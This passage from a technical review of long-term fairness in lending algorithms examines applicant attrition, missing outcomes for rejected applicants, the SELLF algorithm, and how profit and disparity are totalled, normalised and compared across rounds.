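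A gap in approval rates can also shrink because rejected people leave. In the original example with three bands, the bank approves 80 of 100 applicants in A and 50 of 100 in B, a gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose half of B's rejected applicants don't come back, but all of A's do. The bank now approves 50 of 75 applicants in B, or 67%, and the gap falls to 13 points. If everyone the bank rejected in either group stays away, it approves all who are left and the gap is zero. It still lends to the same 130 people and earns the same 21.2, so it appears to have reached parity without giving up any profit.

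In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated this kind of departure over five rounds. Each applicant can see the bank's decisions on ten acquaintances, eight of them from the same group. Applicants who could repay a loan leave if the bank rejects them twice in a row. Rejected applicants also leave if they see more rejections in their own group than in the other.

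| Requirement on the bank | Still applying in round 5 | Largest difference between groups in share still applying | Long-term unfairness in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 26.6 points | 0.24 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 9.4 points | 0.61 |
| Equal opportunity | 22% | 6.6 points | 0.33 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24% | 3.2 points | 0.05 |

The last requirement is that an applicant's chance of approval at a later date should not depend on their group. The unfairness measure is how much the groups' outcomes diverge as applicants' features change, where zero is perfectly fair.

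With no requirement, the 26.6-point difference appeared by the second round. The bank then looked less unfair than in a version of the simulation where nobody could leave. Dankloff and colleagues call this survivorship bias, because the measure covers only the people who stayed. Requiring demographic parity overcorrected, and the other group left faster.

The size of these effects is weak evidence about real lenders. The simulation removes applicants whom the bank correctly identifies as future defaulters, so not everyone who left did so because they felt unfairly treated. One group's features also improve by 1.0 in every round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides, which builds some of the divergence into the model. The study also measures accuracy rather than profit. It does show that a lender should compare approvals with the number of people who might have applied, as well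 as with the number who did.

### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is what improves when the bank approves someone. In the models of Liu and colleagues, Jabbari and Wang, and Valdrighi and colleagues, a repaid loan makes the borrower more likely to repay the next one, so the bank can recover the cost of a risky approval. In Eutopia the chance of repayment never changes. The lender's only later benefit is more applications, so it is not surprising that wealth parity still costs a third of the profit or more.

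Rising credit scores don't show which assumption is right, since a repayment may only reveal how likely the borrower already was to repay. Suppose applicants with an estimated repayment chance of 0.70 are an even mix of people whose true chances are 0.85 and 0.55, and loans don't change those chances. The bank should raise its estimate to 0.73 after a repayment and lower it to 0.625 after a default, so the average estimate stays at 0.70. The bank can still gain by lending again to those who repaid, but the expected profit in the next round is 0.0175, less than the expected loss of 0.02 on the first loan. The groups also come no closer in their true ability to repay.

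The trial in South Africa offers some evidence that loans can change people's circumstances, because applicants randomly selected for reconsideration were more likely to be employed months later. It did not measure whether a first loan made a person more likely to repay a second.

The studies also differ in whose outcomes they count. Eutopia's equal-opportunity lender looks fair when judged by approvals among applicants but unfair when judged by wealth. In the credit-score experiments, helping the worse-off group raised the bank's later profit, but equalising the groups reduced it. Jabbari and Wang compare mean scores, which can converge even though their investment policy permanently excludes anyone who defaults once. The policy would look less attractive if the welfare of those defaulters counted separately.

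Much of the remaining difference between results comes from how long the lender has to recover a loss. Any finite loss can be negligible in a theorem with no time limit, while Valdrighi and colleagues ignore the first round and stop after the second. A real bank bears the first-round loss, has limited time to recover it, and must keep the customer to do so. At a repayment chance of 0.70, the bank gives up 0.02 now for an expected 0.035 in the next round. If half of the borrowers who repay take their next loan from a competitor, the 0.035 falls to 0.0175, and the bank no longer recovers its loss by the end of that round.

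## How can disparity be measured when rejected applicants' outcomes are unknown?

A lender can calculate approval rates and realised profit from its own records. The profit forgone by rejecting people who would have repaid, the share of each group's would-be defaulters who got loans, and equal opportunity all depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody observed.

An obvious shortcut is to calculate everything for approved applicants only. The ten applicants from the first example show what goes wrong.

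| Measure | A, everyone | B, everyone | A, approved only | B, approved only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would repay | 80% | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of decisions that were right | 60% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of repayers who got a loan | 75% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

On the first two measures the groups are equal, but the shortcut puts B 25 points ahead. On equal opportunity, the last row, the true gap is 25 points, but the shortcut puts it at zero. The shortcut always gives zero on this measure because it calculates the share of approved repayers who were approved, which is 100% in any group that has approved repayers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that a zero gap among approved applicants doesn't guarantee a zero gap overall on any of the three measures. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under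 Selective Labels*, also warn against the shortcut and define disparity over all applicants.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes predicting the missing outcomes with a model that estimates each rejected applicant's probability of repaying. A random draw with that probability then decides whether the applicant counts as a repayer. The bank uses real outcomes for the applicants it approved and predicted outcomes for those it rejected.

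Let r be a group's rejection rate and ε the average prediction error among its rejected applicants, meaning the predicted repayment rate minus the true one. Filling in changes the group's apparent repayment rate by r × ε, so

filled-in gap = true gap + (r_B·ε_B − r_A·ε_A),

where the gap is B's repayment rate minus A's. Suppose 100 people apply from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
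| Approved | 60 | 40 |
| Approved and repay | 54 | 36 |
| Rejected | 40 | 60 |
| Rejected, would repay | 16 | 40 |
| Rejected, predicted to repay | 16 | 34 |

In group B, 76% of applicants would actually repay, compared with 70% in group A, a gap of 0.06. The predictions for A are right on average, but those for B's rejected applicants undercount repayers by 6 in 60, an error of −0.10. When predictions fill in the missing outcomes, the measured gap is 0.06 + 0.6 × (−0.10) = 0, so the groups look equally likely to repay even though B's applicants are more likely to. An error in the other direction could hide a real disadvantage.

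The same error makes the bank's decisions look better than they are. The six people in B whom the model wrongly labels as defaulters count as correct rejections, which raises the share of right decisions in B from 56% to 62%. They also drop out of the count of repayers whom the bank turned away. B's approval rate among repayers is really 36/76, or 47%, but appears to be 36/70, or 51%. In general,

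filled-in approval rate among repayers = true rate × (1 − r·ε/φ),

where φ is the group's filled-in repayment rate. A bank that assumes every rejected applicant would have defaulted gets 100% for both groups, which is the approved-only result again.

### What the bank can conclude without predictions

Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, the bank can only calculate a range for each group's approval rate among repayers. B's rate is 37.5% if all 60 people the bank rejected in B would have repaid, and 100% if none would have. For A, the range is 57% to 100%. The true gap is 30 points in A's favour, but the bank's files are consistent with any gap from 63 points in A's favour to 43 in B's.

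A modest assumption narrows the possible range a lot. If the bank can defend the claim that 40% to 70% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, the gap must be between 6 and 31 points in A's favour. The bank then knows which group is worse off, though not by exactly how much.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this kind of reasoning to the whole frontier between fairness and accuracy. Without assumptions about why outcomes are missing, the data generally determine only a set of possible frontiers. When accuracy means the share of right decisions and fairness means equal approval rates, that set may still be enough to show that a bank's current rule can't be on the frontier. In that case, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the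 missing outcomes are. This would be useful in a discrimination case that depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The software and applications are still in development.

### When is the filled-in gap good enough?

Suppose the bank wants the true gap to be at most 5 points. By the decomposition, this is guaranteed if the filled-in gap and the distortion from the predictions, r_B·ε_B − r_A·ε_A, are each at most 2.5 points in either direction. The worked example meets the first condition, with a filled-in gap of zero, but not the second, because the distortion is 6 points.

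If there is no error in A, the average error in B can be at most 4.2 points when the rejection rate in B is 60%, and at most 12.5 points when it is 20%. A bank can therefore make its measurements more reliable by predicting better or rejecting fewer people. The conditions for equal opportunity have the same form but are stricter.

The bank doesn't know its errors among the rejected, so it has to estimate them from its borrowers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does this with inverse-probability weighting, giving the most weight to borrowers who resemble the people the bank now rejects. Within a group, each borrower's weight is proportional to

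(chance of rejection under the current rule) / (chance of approval by at least one rule so far).

Suppose the bank has used ten rules, each of which gave one type of applicant a 10% chance of approval and another a 90% chance. The weights are proportional to 0.9/0.65 = 1.38 and 0.1/1 = 0.1, so a borrower of the first type counts about 14 times as much as one of the second.

That denominator is correct if each applicant appears in the file once and has faced all ten rules. If new people apply every quarter, the bank should use the average chance of approval instead, and a borrower of the first type should count 81 times as much. The printed formula would then give too little weight to the people the bank knows least about.

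The paper adds a safety margin to the estimated error. The margin shrinks as the bank makes more loans and widens as approved and rejected applicants become less alike. If the errors plus their margins are small enough, the true gap should be within the tolerance with high probability.

This last step mistakenly uses the margin as a limit on the error's size, when it is only an upper limit on the error. If the upper limit for B is +0.02, an error of −0.10 satisfies it, and the bank could wrongly conclude that the distortion is small. A limit in both directions would fix the proof.

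As before, the weighting works only if the bank gave every type of applicant some chance of approval and based its decisions only on recorded features. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, describe staff who reject people with good scores because of a court judgment for debt, which may not be among the recorded features.

### The SELLF algorithm

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* turns the conditions into a learning algorithm called SELLF (for "selective labels in long-term fairness"). It builds on proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a decision rule in small steps:

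1. The current rule gives each applicant a chance of approval, and the prediction model fills in the outcomes of those it rejects.
2. The model retrains on the approved applicants, weighted to resemble all applicants.
3. The algorithm adjusts the rule to earn more over the long run, with a penalty whenever the filled-in gap exceeds half the tolerance.
4. A second penalty, based on the squared weights, pushes the rule to approve more people of the types it has rarely approved.

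In a lending test without the second penalty, the largest weight reached about 10 in one group but rose above 150 in the disadvantaged group, so a few borrowers could dominate the estimate. When the penalty was too strong, the rule approved too many people and the true gap widened.

The main experiments simulate three settings, with a target gap of at most 0.05 between groups. In the first, a lender assesses applicants with credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise by one after a repayment and fall by one after a default. A repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8, so the lender breaks even when 80% of loans are repaid. The fairness measure is equal opportunity. The second setting uses the Florida COMPAS records to simulate decisions about releasing defendants, and the measure is the gap in how often those decisions are right for each group. In the third, a school selects students for an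 exam-preparation programme, and the measure is the gap in the share who would pass.

The table compares SELLF with an algorithm that only maximises reward and with one that is given every outcome, including those of rejected people. The figures exclude the stock of 1,000 that every algorithm starts with.

| Algorithm | Lending: gap | Lending: reward | Release: gap | Release: reward | School: gap | School: reward |
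|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.38 | 625 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.15 | 220 |
| Sees all outcomes | 0.05 | 157 | 0.08 | −80 | 0.12 | 69 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 | 0.05 | −9 | 0.12 | 132 |

In lending, SELLF nearly closed the gap but gave up 61% of the reward. The paper reports rewards with the starting stock included, which makes the loss look like 23%. (Its text also gives SELLF's gap as 0.05, not 0.03.)

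The best evidence that measurement matters comes from POCAR, an algorithm that normally uses all applicants' outcomes. When the researchers measured equal opportunity only on approved applicants during its training, its actual gap in the lending simulation was 0.37, almost the same as with no fairness aim. The gap measured on approved applicants was always zero, so the fairness penalty had no effect.

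SELLF earned more than POCAR with full information in all three settings, without a wider gap in any of them. The best possible rule with full information would do at least as well as SELLF, so POCAR's results are not an upper limit on what a lender could achieve. The two algorithms use different penalties, and SELLF approved more people in the lending simulation. The researchers trained each algorithm only once and then ran it ten times, so the reported variation doesn't include differences between training runs.

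Some other results are less favourable to SELLF. In the lending simulation, the gap in the share of right decisions was 0.07 with SELLF and 0.04 with the reward-only algorithm. The gap in the share who would repay ended at 0.42 with every algorithm. In the release setting with equal opportunity, a variant of SELLF achieved a gap of zero by releasing almost nobody.

That variant rejects anyone whose chance of approval would be below 25%, so it breaks the requirement that everyone has some chance of approval. It still kept the gap at 0.05 in the main lending test and earned 326, more than standard SELLF. This result is encouraging for lenders that won't approve very risky applicants. But the simulation has only ten scores, and repayment rises with the score, so predicting outcomes for people the variant never approves is probably easier there than in real lending.

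### When the recorded outcomes are wrong too

These methods treat the recorded outcomes of approved applicants as true. Suppose clerks record four of B's 36 repaid loans as defaults, an error of −0.10 among the 40 borrowers. If m is this recording error, then

apparent repayment rate = true rate + r·ε + (1 − r)·m.

For B, this is 76% − 6 − 4 = 66%. The weighting can't detect the clerks' error because it compares the predictions with the same faulty records, so a model that reproduced the clerks' bias perfectly would appear to have no error.

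Even accurate repayment records depend on how the lender defines a bad loan. The lender that Kozodoi and colleagues studied classed a loan as bad if the customer fell at least three months behind. A loan that was later repaid in full would still count as bad, although the lender might have made money on it.

Lee and colleagues avoid these problems by judging their five rules against applicants' true repayment, which their simulation generates before adding any recording bias. This is the right measure for studying how the rules work, but no lender has this information. Under measurement bias, the counterfactual rule's decisions were about equally accurate for both groups, but a lender that relied on its own records could conclude that the rule had approved too many people in B and might drop it.

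The results on approval rates are the easiest to test, because a lender can run a pilot and count approvals. The lender can also compare profits if it uses the money it received instead of its repayment labels. It can't directly check the results on error rates, and it can't use them to choose a rule for its kind of bias without outside evidence of what that bias is.

Hardt and colleagues see measures like equal opportunity as a way to find problems that need closer investigation. They do not consider satisfying such a measure conclusive proof of fairness, even when the outcomes are known.

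### What a random sample can supply

Kozodoi and colleagues had a random sample of all applicants to Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of 1,967 loans approved at random, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo made in the normal way.

They used the sample to test several ways of estimating how well a credit model would perform on all applicants. One task was to predict the share of bad loans if the lender approved only the safest 20% to 40% of them.

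| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 3.6 |
| Reweight approved applicants | 3.2 |
| Combine weights with predicted outcomes | 11.7 |
| Fill in outcomes at random from existing risk scores | 1.3 |

The last method repeats the random draws many times and averages the results. Its success supports filling in missing outcomes, but the study didn't compare demographic groups, and a method can be accurate overall while it overestimates outcomes for one group and underestimates them for another.

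A random sample also has to come from the right population. Monedo's file has 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications. If that were the normal mix, at most 58% of all applicants could be bad risks, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, but 66% of the loans in the random sample were bad. The paper reports that Monedo historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants. At those rates, the sample implies that 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have been bad risks.

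Measuring a gap between groups takes many more loans than measuring an overall rate. About 670 of the 1,967 borrowers repaid. If a fifth of those who repaid were in group B, the estimated equal-opportunity gap would have a margin of error of up to 9 or 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 28,000 random loans. With the running example's payoffs and the same 66% default rate, each loan would lose 0.52 on average.

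Unlike weighting, the sample can supply outcomes for people the bank would have rejected for unrecorded reasons. It doesn't include people who never applied, and it gets out of date as applicants change. The same clerks record the random loans, so the sample doesn't correct their errors, and the bank would still have to check those records against its accounts.

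## How should profit and disparity be compared over time?

Two researchers can run the same simulation and disagree about which rule is better because they total the results over different numbers of rounds. Suppose rule P earns 10 units in every round. Rule Q explores at first, so it earns 7 units in each of the first three rounds and 11 in every later round.

| Period counted | Profit of P | Profit of Q |
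|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 100 | 98 |
| 12 rounds | 120 | 120 |
| 20 rounds | 200 | 208 |
| No time limit, discount factor 0.9 | 100 | 99.2 |

Q gives up 3 units a round for three rounds and then gains 1 unit a round. With a discount factor γ and no time limit, the gains outweigh the initial losses only if 4γ³ > 3, so γ must be above about 0.909. At γ = 0.9, the gains never make up for the losses, no matter how many rounds follow.

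The discount factor should come from the lender's cost of money. If a round is a quarter, a factor of 0.9 makes a unit of profit a year from now worth 0.66 today, which is equivalent to an annual interest rate of 52%. A lender that pays 10% a year would use a quarterly factor of about 0.976, and with that factor Q would overtake P in round 14.

Whether there seems to be a trade-off can also depend on the time horizon. Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations*, model a college that admits a fixed share of applicants in each round. Social bias lowers the disadvantaged group's chance of success, and each round's admissions change the strength of that bias. The college aims only for successful students, but a more patient college gives more weight to later rounds. In the first round alone, more patient colleges had fewer successful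 students and less bias, which looked like a trade-off. Over 150 rounds, they had more successful students and less bias.

Part of that second result may come from the scoring. Segal and colleagues score each policy with the same discount factor they used to find it. At a factor of 0.2, the first round carries 80% of the weight, so the least patient colleges' scores barely reflect the rest of the 150 rounds. Scoring every policy with the same set of weights would show how much of the pattern remains.

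### Ways to add up disparity

Profits can be added across rounds, but approval gaps also have a direction. Let D_t be group A's approval rate minus group B's in round t, and let G_t be the absolute value of D_t. Let S be the number of approved applicants and N the total number of applicants. Suppose group A's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher than group B's for five rounds, then 10 points lower for the next five.

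| Measure | Formula | Result in the example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-round gap | G_T | 10 points | Every earlier round |
| Signed mean | (D₁ + … + D_T) / T | 0 | Gaps in opposite directions |
| Mean absolute gap | (G₁ + … + G_T) / T | 10 points | Which group was ahead |
| Worst round | largest of G₁, …, G_T | 10 points | How often large gaps occurred |
| Discounted sum | G₁ + γ·G₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹·G_T | 65 points if γ is 0.9 | Gaps in late rounds |
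| Limit in every round | G_t ≤ δ for every t | Fails if δ is 5 points | How far a gap is from the limit |
| Parity of cumulative benefits | total S_A / total N_A − total S_B / total N_B | 0 if applicant numbers are constant | When each group got its loans |

The final-round gap is the easiest measure to report, and Lee and colleagues use it for their main rankings. Segal and colleagues object that it cannot distinguish a policy that discriminates only in the first of 20 rounds from one that discriminates in every round except the last.

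*Don't Throw it Away!* uses a signed mean, which it calls effective demographic parity, for the whole learning period. For rounds 125 to 200, it reports the mean absolute gap and the standard deviation of that gap, to show whether a bank could safely stop updating its rule at any point. In the example above, the gap is always 10 points, so the standard deviation would be zero, and neither figure would show that the favoured group had changed.

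Another problem with absolute gaps is that random differences between groups don't cancel out over time. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each group in each round and approves each applicant with probability one half. The rule treats both groups the same, but the mean absolute gap in approval rates would be about 5.6 percentage points, and the largest gap in 20 rounds would typically be about 15. The signed mean would be close to zero. A researcher can also report the absolute gaps that an even-handed lottery with the same numbers would produce, as a baseline.

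A limit on disparity in every round is a limit on the worst-round measure. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) calls such requirements slot-fairness and those that cover the whole period horizon-fairness, which it considers more practical. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* allows for two versions, one requiring the gap to be close to zero in every round and the other only as the number of rounds grows without limit. The second version permits any gap for any finite time, so on its own it doesn't limit the gap for people who apply in the next ten years.

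### Which rounds should count most?

Discounting disparity like profit gives the most weight to the earliest rounds. That suits a bank choosing a rule today, but an auditor looking back may care more about recent conduct. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes discounting the past instead. It also warns against judging each round separately, since small advantages to the same person can add up to a large difference.

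The direction of discounting can change whether A or B comes out ahead. In the example, if D_t keeps its sign and γ is 0.9, A is ahead by 2.6 points on average when early rounds get more weight, and B is ahead by the same amount when recent rounds do.

Another option is to count only recent decisions. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, calculate the gap over a sliding window of past decisions and give it a minus sign, so that a learning algorithm can maximise it and the best possible score is zero. They point out that fairness over one window does not guarantee fairness over shorter periods within it or over longer periods. In the example, the gap over a five-round window would be 10 points in round 5, 2 points in rounds 7 and 8, and 10 points again in round 10, even though the bank's treatment of the groups was equally uneven throughout.

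Cimpean and colleagues also test a window whose length adjusts automatically. It gives older decisions less weight and drops them once they no longer change the result by more than a chosen amount. They tried both kinds of window in simulations of hiring and credit-card fraud detection. Window length made little difference to group fairness in hiring, but it strongly affected which trade-offs the algorithm found in fraud detection. They suggest this is because the two groups of customers had different fraud rates. A lender whose groups of borrowers repay at different rates should therefore test several window lengths.

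Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, do not discount within a fixed horizon. In their experiments, the disparity in a round is half the squared gap. Squaring makes one round with a 20-point gap count as much as four rounds with 10-point gaps, although the mean absolute gap would treat the four rounds as twice as bad. Their cumulative measure, "distortion", is the amount by which total disparity exceeds an allowance:

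distortion = max(0, total disparity − allowance).

Gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel here, because a square is never negative. But when Yin and colleagues add up many episodes, each with its own allowance, they take the maximum only at the end, so an episode with disparity below its allowance can offset one with disparity above it. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with high probability, total distortion grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total may keep growing.

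### Loans in proportion to applicants

Averaging the gaps from each round gives a round with few decisions as much weight as one with many. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be misleading.

| | Blue group | Red group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 of 1 approved | 0 of 100 approved | 0 |
| Round 2 | 100 of 100 approved | 1 of 1 approved | 0 |
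| Both rounds | 100 of 101 approved | 1 of 101 approved | 98 points |

The gap in approval rates is zero in every round, but across all rounds nearly all the blue applicants got a loan and nearly all the red applicants did not. Xu and colleagues therefore divide each group's total approvals by its total number of applicants and compare the results. The same approach works for equal opportunity if the bank counts only applicants who would repay, but the bank then needs to know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Palit and colleagues also track cumulative approval rates among applicants who would repay.

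Averaging the gaps from each round can also affect who gets a loan. Suppose the bank gives its one red loan in round 1 instead of round 2. The red group still has one loan in total, but the gaps in the two rounds now add up to 99 points instead of zero. A bank that wanted a good score would therefore favor the red applicant in round 2. Xu and colleagues call this preference temporal discrimination, and their pooled measure avoids it.

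The pooled figure does not prove that the bank treated the groups differently. The bank may have had no money to lend in round 1 and plenty in round 2, and red applicants may have applied mostly in round 1. Someone who thinks fairness means equal treatment of people who apply in the same round would see nothing wrong, while someone who cares about each group's access to credit would object. The pooled measure also lets opposite gaps cancel, and it leaves out people who have stopped applying. Reporting the gap in each round next to it addresses the timing and cancellation problems, but not the missing applicants.

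Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, require the groups to have equal cumulative benefits, with later benefits discounted. If getting a loan is the benefit and a_t is a group's approval rate in round t, the quantity to equalise is

(1 − γ) × (a₁ + γ·a₂ + γ²·a₃ + …).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. A bank may favour A early and compensate B later, but later rounds count for less, so B's advantage must be larger than A's was. With γ at 0.9, it takes a 17-point advantage for B over five rounds to offset a 10-point advantage for A over the previous five. The later loans may go to different people in B from the ones who missed out.

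Xu and colleagues also criticize this measure, but their criticism matters less in Wen and colleagues' model, where the same people stay in the population and each group's size is constant. Rates from different rounds then have the same denominator, so averaging them without discounting gives the same result as pooling. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) classifies all these totals as cumulative group fairness, but they can give different results for the same bank.

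### Matching the periods

A common shortcut is to plot cumulative profit against the gap in the last round. This counts a rule's early losses but not its early disparity. If rule P has a 10-point gap in every round, while rule Q has a 30-point gap in the first three rounds and a 5-point gap after that, then from the fourth round on the plot shows Q with the smaller gap and leaves out its first three rounds.

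| What the researcher compares | P | Q | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit and final gap, 10 rounds | 100 and 10 points | 98 and 5 points | Q halves the gap for 2% of profit |
| Total profit and mean absolute gap, 10 rounds | 100 and 10 points | 98 and 12.5 points | P is better on both |
| Total profit and mean absolute gap, 20 rounds | 200 and 10 points | 208 and 8.75 points | Q is better on both |
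| Profit and gap in round 10 only | 10 and 10 points | 11 and 5 points | Q is better on both |

The trade-off in the first row exists only because the two figures cover different periods. The other rows help answer sensible questions, such as how the rules performed over ten rounds or how they perform once they have settled down. To judge whether a costly start was worth it, a bank needs totals for both profit and disparity.

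Profit and disparity should also have the same discount factor, unless there is a reason to use different ones. Xu and colleagues apply the same factor to profit, approvals and applications. A bank might reasonably discount profit because it could invest the money elsewhere, but it is harder to justify giving an unfair refusal less weight because it happens next year.

### What normalising does to profit

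Researchers often rescale profits to put different datasets on one chart. Results from Wen and colleagues' lending simulation show how much the rescaling method matters. The simulated bank keeps an estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying and updates it after every loan. A refusal makes the applicant less able to repay in future, for example because they turn to a more expensive lender. The reward is expected profit minus a penalty for risk. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rewards.

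| Rule | Gap | Reward | Share of highest reward | Rescaled from lowest (0%) to highest (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parity requirement | 0.42 | 10.43 | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, assuming loans don't change applicants | 0.14 | 10.41 | 99.8% | 95% |
| Parity, allowing for those changes | 0.10 | 10.40 | 99.7% | 93% |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 0 | 10.00 | 95.9% | 0% |

The last rule ignores applicants' chances of repayment, as the bank must if it has to satisfy parity for any pool of applicants. It earns 4% less than the most profitable rule, but on the rescaled measure it appears to earn nothing. Adding a bad fifth rule with a reward of 5 would raise the last rule's rescaled score from 0% to 92%, even though the last rule would not change.

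Dividing by the highest reward is safer, and the price of fairness that Jabbari and Wang use already does this. The result still depends on what counts as profit. If the bank had fixed costs of 10 on this scale, its best profit would be 0.43, and giving everyone the same chance would eliminate it. Adding a large constant to profit instead makes a loss look smaller, as when the starting stock of 1,000 made SELLF's 61% loss of reward look like 23%.

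The highest reward may also be unknown. Cimpean and colleagues scale their results by the best reward that a separate, profit-only algorithm reached (about 46.5 in hiring and 906 in fraud detection). If that algorithm missed a better policy, every other policy looks closer to the best possible than it is. Readers can check for all of these effects if the study reports profit in its original units, along with the costs included in it.

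### Putting profit and disparity together

The lending rules from the single-round example are enough to compare the main methods. With one threshold for everyone, the bank earns 21.2 with a gap of 30 points. It earns 20.2 with a gap of 10 points under partial levelling down, and 19.7 with no gap under full levelling down.

A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for disparity from profit. With a penalty of 0.04 units per point of disparity, the single threshold scores highest, and at 0.06, full levelling down does. At 0.05, both tie with partial levelling down, so no penalty makes partial levelling down the sole winner. A researcher who tries many weights may therefore never find partial levelling down, the compromise that a regulator would prefer.

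The weight states how much profit a point of disparity is worth, and that is a moral or political judgement. It can also change over time. One of Yin and colleagues' algorithms minimises

(1 − t/T) × loss + (t/T) × disparity

in each round t. The loss here measures errors in the decisions. In a 150-round run, disparity has a weight of 10% in round 15 and 100% in the last round. Yin and colleagues chose this to let the algorithm accept disparity early in exchange for a better position later. The people who apply early bear the cost of that choice.

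A fixed limit on disparity avoids the need to put a price on it. If the limit is 10 points, partial levelling down is the best choice because it earns the most profit of the rules that meet the limit. This limit implies that a gap of 9.9 points needs no improvement, while no amount of profit could justify a gap of 10.1. That makes sense if the limit comes from a law or a company's stated policy. If the researcher chose the limit, readers should see the results for several limits.

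The Pareto frontier keeps all three rules and leaves the choice to someone else. Cimpean and colleagues recommend this because the people affected can rarely say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) also compares whole frontiers, because comparing single points would implicitly fix one trade-off. Choosing the axes still requires judgement, since the axes determine whether a rule such as levelling up is on the frontier. If the frontiers of two methods cross, neither method is better overall.

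Some researchers settle such cases by measuring the area a frontier encloses, called its hypervolume. They pick a reference point with low profit and high disparity, draw a rectangle from it to each rule on the frontier, and measure the area the rectangles together cover. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the main argument for this measure. If every rule on one frontier is beaten by a rule on another, the better frontier always has the larger area.

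When neither frontier is better at every point, the choice of reference point can determine the result of the comparison. For example, one method might offer only partial levelling down and another only full levelling down.

| Reference point | Area for partial levelling down | Area for full levelling down |
|---|---|---|
| Profit 10, gap 30 points | 10.2 × 20 = 204 | 9.7 × 30 = 291 |
| Profit 19, gap 30 points | 1.2 × 20 = 24 | 0.7 × 30 = 21 |

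Moving the reference profit from 10 to 19 reverses the ranking. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) moves the reference point to favour fairness, arguing that the usual area treats both aims equally although fairness is harder to improve. That preference is legitimate, but a reader who sees only the final areas would not notice it. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) takes a better approach by checking how the ranking of methods changes across 30 reference points.

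*First-See-Then-Design* adds a measure that is easier to interpret. At each profit level that both methods can reach, it subtracts one method's fairness from the other's, then adds up the differences. This needs no reference point, but it weights every profit level equally, including those no bank would accept. If the frontiers cross, gains at one end can also cancel losses at the other. For a bank that has to earn at least 20 units, the difference in fairness at 20 is more useful than either area.

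### Setting up a sound comparison

The first comparison should have every rule approve the same number of loans. In the three-band example, parity costs 7% of profit if the bank may make fewer loans and 15% if it still has to make 130. If one rule may cut lending and another may not, the comparison mixes the effect of whom they approve with the effect of how many. Fixing the number of loans hides the benefit of a rule that stops lending at the right time, so a second comparison can let each rule set its own number.

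Researchers should test every rule on the same applicants. In a simulation, they can do this by generating each applicant, including whether they would repay, before applying any rule. Lotteries need a separate stream of random numbers; otherwise, one extra draw under one rule will change all the later applicants. Yin and colleagues start all their algorithms from the same 16 populations, and *Don't Throw it Away!* uses the same ten random seeds for every method.

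Shared seeds help most when the researcher subtracts one rule's result from the other's within each run and then averages the differences. On the credit data in *Don't Throw it Away!*, with a lenient starting policy, the main method's profit averaged 20.7 hundredths of a unit per applicant, and a method with no fairness aim averaged 21.2. Both had a deviation of 0.5. The difference of 0.5 between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.22 if the two methods' results were unrelated across runs, but 0.10 if they mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.8. Readers cannot tell from the published averages which case is closer to the truth.

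Settings should be tuned on data separate from the test data, because if a researcher tries 20 settings and reports the best test result, that result partly reflects luck. *Don't Throw it Away!* chose settings on held-out data with five seeds, then ran the final comparison with ten. Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning. If a method has a fairness weight, the final comparison should include several values of it, since a single value shows only one point on the frontier.

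Researchers should choose several time horizons before they see the results. For every round, they should publish profit, the signed gap, and the number of applicants and approvals in each group, so that readers could calculate any of the measures above. These round-by-round figures would also show late changes in the lead, and might have resolved the contradictory statements about profit in Lee and colleagues' paper.

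Ranks are a poor substitute for these figures. Wen and colleagues' four rules rank first to fourth on reward, but the first three are within 0.3% of each other and the fourth is 4% behind.

Averages pooled across datasets can hide the most useful finding. With the lenient starting policy, the main method in *Don't Throw it Away!* earned more than the method with no fairness aim on the COMPAS data (6.4 against 4.7) and the health data (8.1 against 7.7). It also earned more on average over the three datasets (11.7 against 11.2), and the paper describes it as more profitable in general. But it earned slightly less on the credit data, which a lender would want to know, although its approval gap there was also smaller (8.7 points against 11.5).

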